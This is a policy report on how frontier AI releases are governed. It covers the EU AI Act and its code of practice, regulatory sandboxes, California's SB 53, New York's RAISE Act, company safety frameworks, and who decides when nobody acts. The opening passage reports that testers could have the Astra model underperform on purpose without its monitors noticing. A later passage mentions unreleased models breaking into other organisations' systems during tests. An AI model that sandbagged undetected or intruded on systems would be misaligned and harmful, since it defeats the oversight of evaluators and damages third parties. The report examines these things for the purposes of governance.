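OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justified the release with the company's own evidence, including stronger resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of all outside use in which the model operates tools. It also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform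 on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI said it was still investigating.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether that investigation should have come first. OpenAI made that decision itself, and the overview does not mention what the government's reviewers thought. For later models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November, the public can learn whether officials held a review only if someone involved discloses it. Developers also choose which governments to involve. Anthropic, for example, reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release.

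Congress has not settled who should decide. Altman told Axios that after testifying in 2023, he had expected lawmakers to set a basic framework. Members introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026, but Congress has passed neither. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

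### What Europe requires before release

The European Union has published its procedure, but that procedure does not include an approval either. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send three things to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models:

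| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model passes the threshold, which the Act itself requires | Two weeks after it does so, or after the company knows that it will |
| The company's general framework for managing risks | Within five business days of adopting it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
| A report on the particular model | By the time the company places it on the EU market |

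The model report covers the tests, the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations. A company can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that judgement, and how it decided to proceed. It must also describe any material change in the wider risks. The detailed record of tests and safeguards can come later.

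European rules expressly allow a company to release a model before it has handed over its full evidence. The company must state its conclusion first and support it within about three weeks. That is long by the standards of AI releases, since the whole GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. But it is firmer than Google's promise of a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set no deadline.

These duties apply if the company supplies the model for use in Europe as part of its business, even if the model is free or labelled a preview. They would not apply to a preview with no European customers.

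Under the code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it must not go ahead if they are not. It can release the model without the AI Office's approval of the report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

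### Sandboxes and trials in the real world

The AI Act also provides for supervised trials, mostly of systems built for a particular purpose. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority can stop the testing if it finds serious risks that the company can't reduce, and it writes a report when the company leaves. Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027.

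Companies can also test some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people outside a sandbox. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. A trial can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. This end date is much clearer than that of any AI preview described so far.

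The rules for starting such a trial are less strict. The company submits a plan to the national authority, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The American drug law of 1938 had the same weakness of treating a regulator's silence as approval.

### The research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers can read these provisions in two ways when an unreleased model causes harm during a test, as happened in 2026 when models broke into other organisations' systems.

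On the narrow reading of the Act, the testing exemption covers a hacking exercise on an unreleased model. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and the testers in several of these incidents meant to run a simulation. An accidental internet connection does not obviously turn an exercise into such a trial.

The broader reading is based on the duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and signatories of the code promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It would be odd if a company had to assess a model before release but had no duty when the assessment harmed someone. The exemption also offers little help where the company was testing a model it already sold.

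The narrow reading fits the wording better for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If that reading prevails, European regulators would have the least power during the tests that most resemble an attack, although ordinary laws on hacking and liability would still apply. Companies would also have a reason to describe early access as testing, though that argument weakens once partners start using the model for their ordinary work.

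### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a general safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

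SB 53 does not bar a company from releasing a model before its review is finished, provided the company does not mislead the public about what it has done. The law can still prohibit such a release indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own framework. If the framework requires a certain test before release, releasing the model without that test would break the law, and California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the violation. But the company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

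The law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A company could argue that a small preview falls under this exclusion and publish its report later. This argument would be much stronger for a preview given to a red-teaming firm than for one given to a paying customer who uses the model to write software.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the act close to California's law. The revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, but does not let the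 state delay a model's deployment until a review is complete.

OpenAI wants Congress to turn these laws into a national standard and then stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator. By contrast, in a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy organisations asked it to preserve the states' power to go further. They also called for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

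### The developers' own rules

Since no American law sets the test, the most detailed release rules are the ones the companies wrote for themselves.

| Company and framework | Condition for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | The company judges the risks acceptable and explains its reasoning in published reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
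| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk from any "High" or "Critical" ability | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A safety case is adequate for every critical capability level the model has reached | An internal governance body |

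Anthropic's policy used to contain the firmest promise, which was to pause training or hold back a model if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company stopped committing to do this regardless of what competitors did. TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

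The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the new promise is harder for outsiders to check. They could compare the old one with what the company did, whereas the new one depends on how the company's leaders judge their position in the race. Anthropic has continued to hold models back. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release two months after the change, and in November it announced the delays described earlier.

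OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements after publicly announcing the change and judging that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also committed to halting development of a model with a Critical ability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI was responsible for both specifying the safeguards and judging whether they were good enough.

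None of the three companies gives an outside evaluator a veto. All three require an internal sign-off before the first release, so inaction delays it. But none of their frameworks sets a general time limit on a preview once it has opened.

### What happens if nobody acts

Delay has different effects under each set of rules:

| Rules | Who can refuse or end provisional access | Who can extend it | If nobody acts |
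|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer, while officials can only ask | The developer, in agreement with the government | The developer may release the model, or limited access may continue without a deadline |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The restriction stays |
| EU code of practice | The developer, and the Commission after release | The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late | The model stays on the market |
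| EU real-world trials | The national authority | The company, by up to six months | The trial can usually begin after 30 days, and ends at its time limit |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | The developer | The developer | The model stays available |
| Company frameworks | Senior management | Senior management | A new model stays inside, but an open preview continues |

China's filing regime has a stricter default, since a provider waits for the regulator to accept its filing before opening a service to everyone. Elsewhere, a model that already has users usually stays available if no one acts. The main exception is an export control order, under which Anthropic had to wait until the Commerce Department reversed its decision.

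### Separating the tester from the judge

Under the executive order, the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered model and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the government able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who can work with classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers.

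The same proposal would have NIST, the government's standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A power company or a hospital could then see whether it qualified without lobbying for access. Published criteria would have been useful in June, when OpenAI and the government chose about 20 customers and neither explained the choice.

Adding another assessor would take time and money, and the research centres are less independent than they may seem. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and is also a large potential user of the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres could tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor, but they could not release a model that officials wanted to keep restricted, or stop one that a developer was determined to launch.
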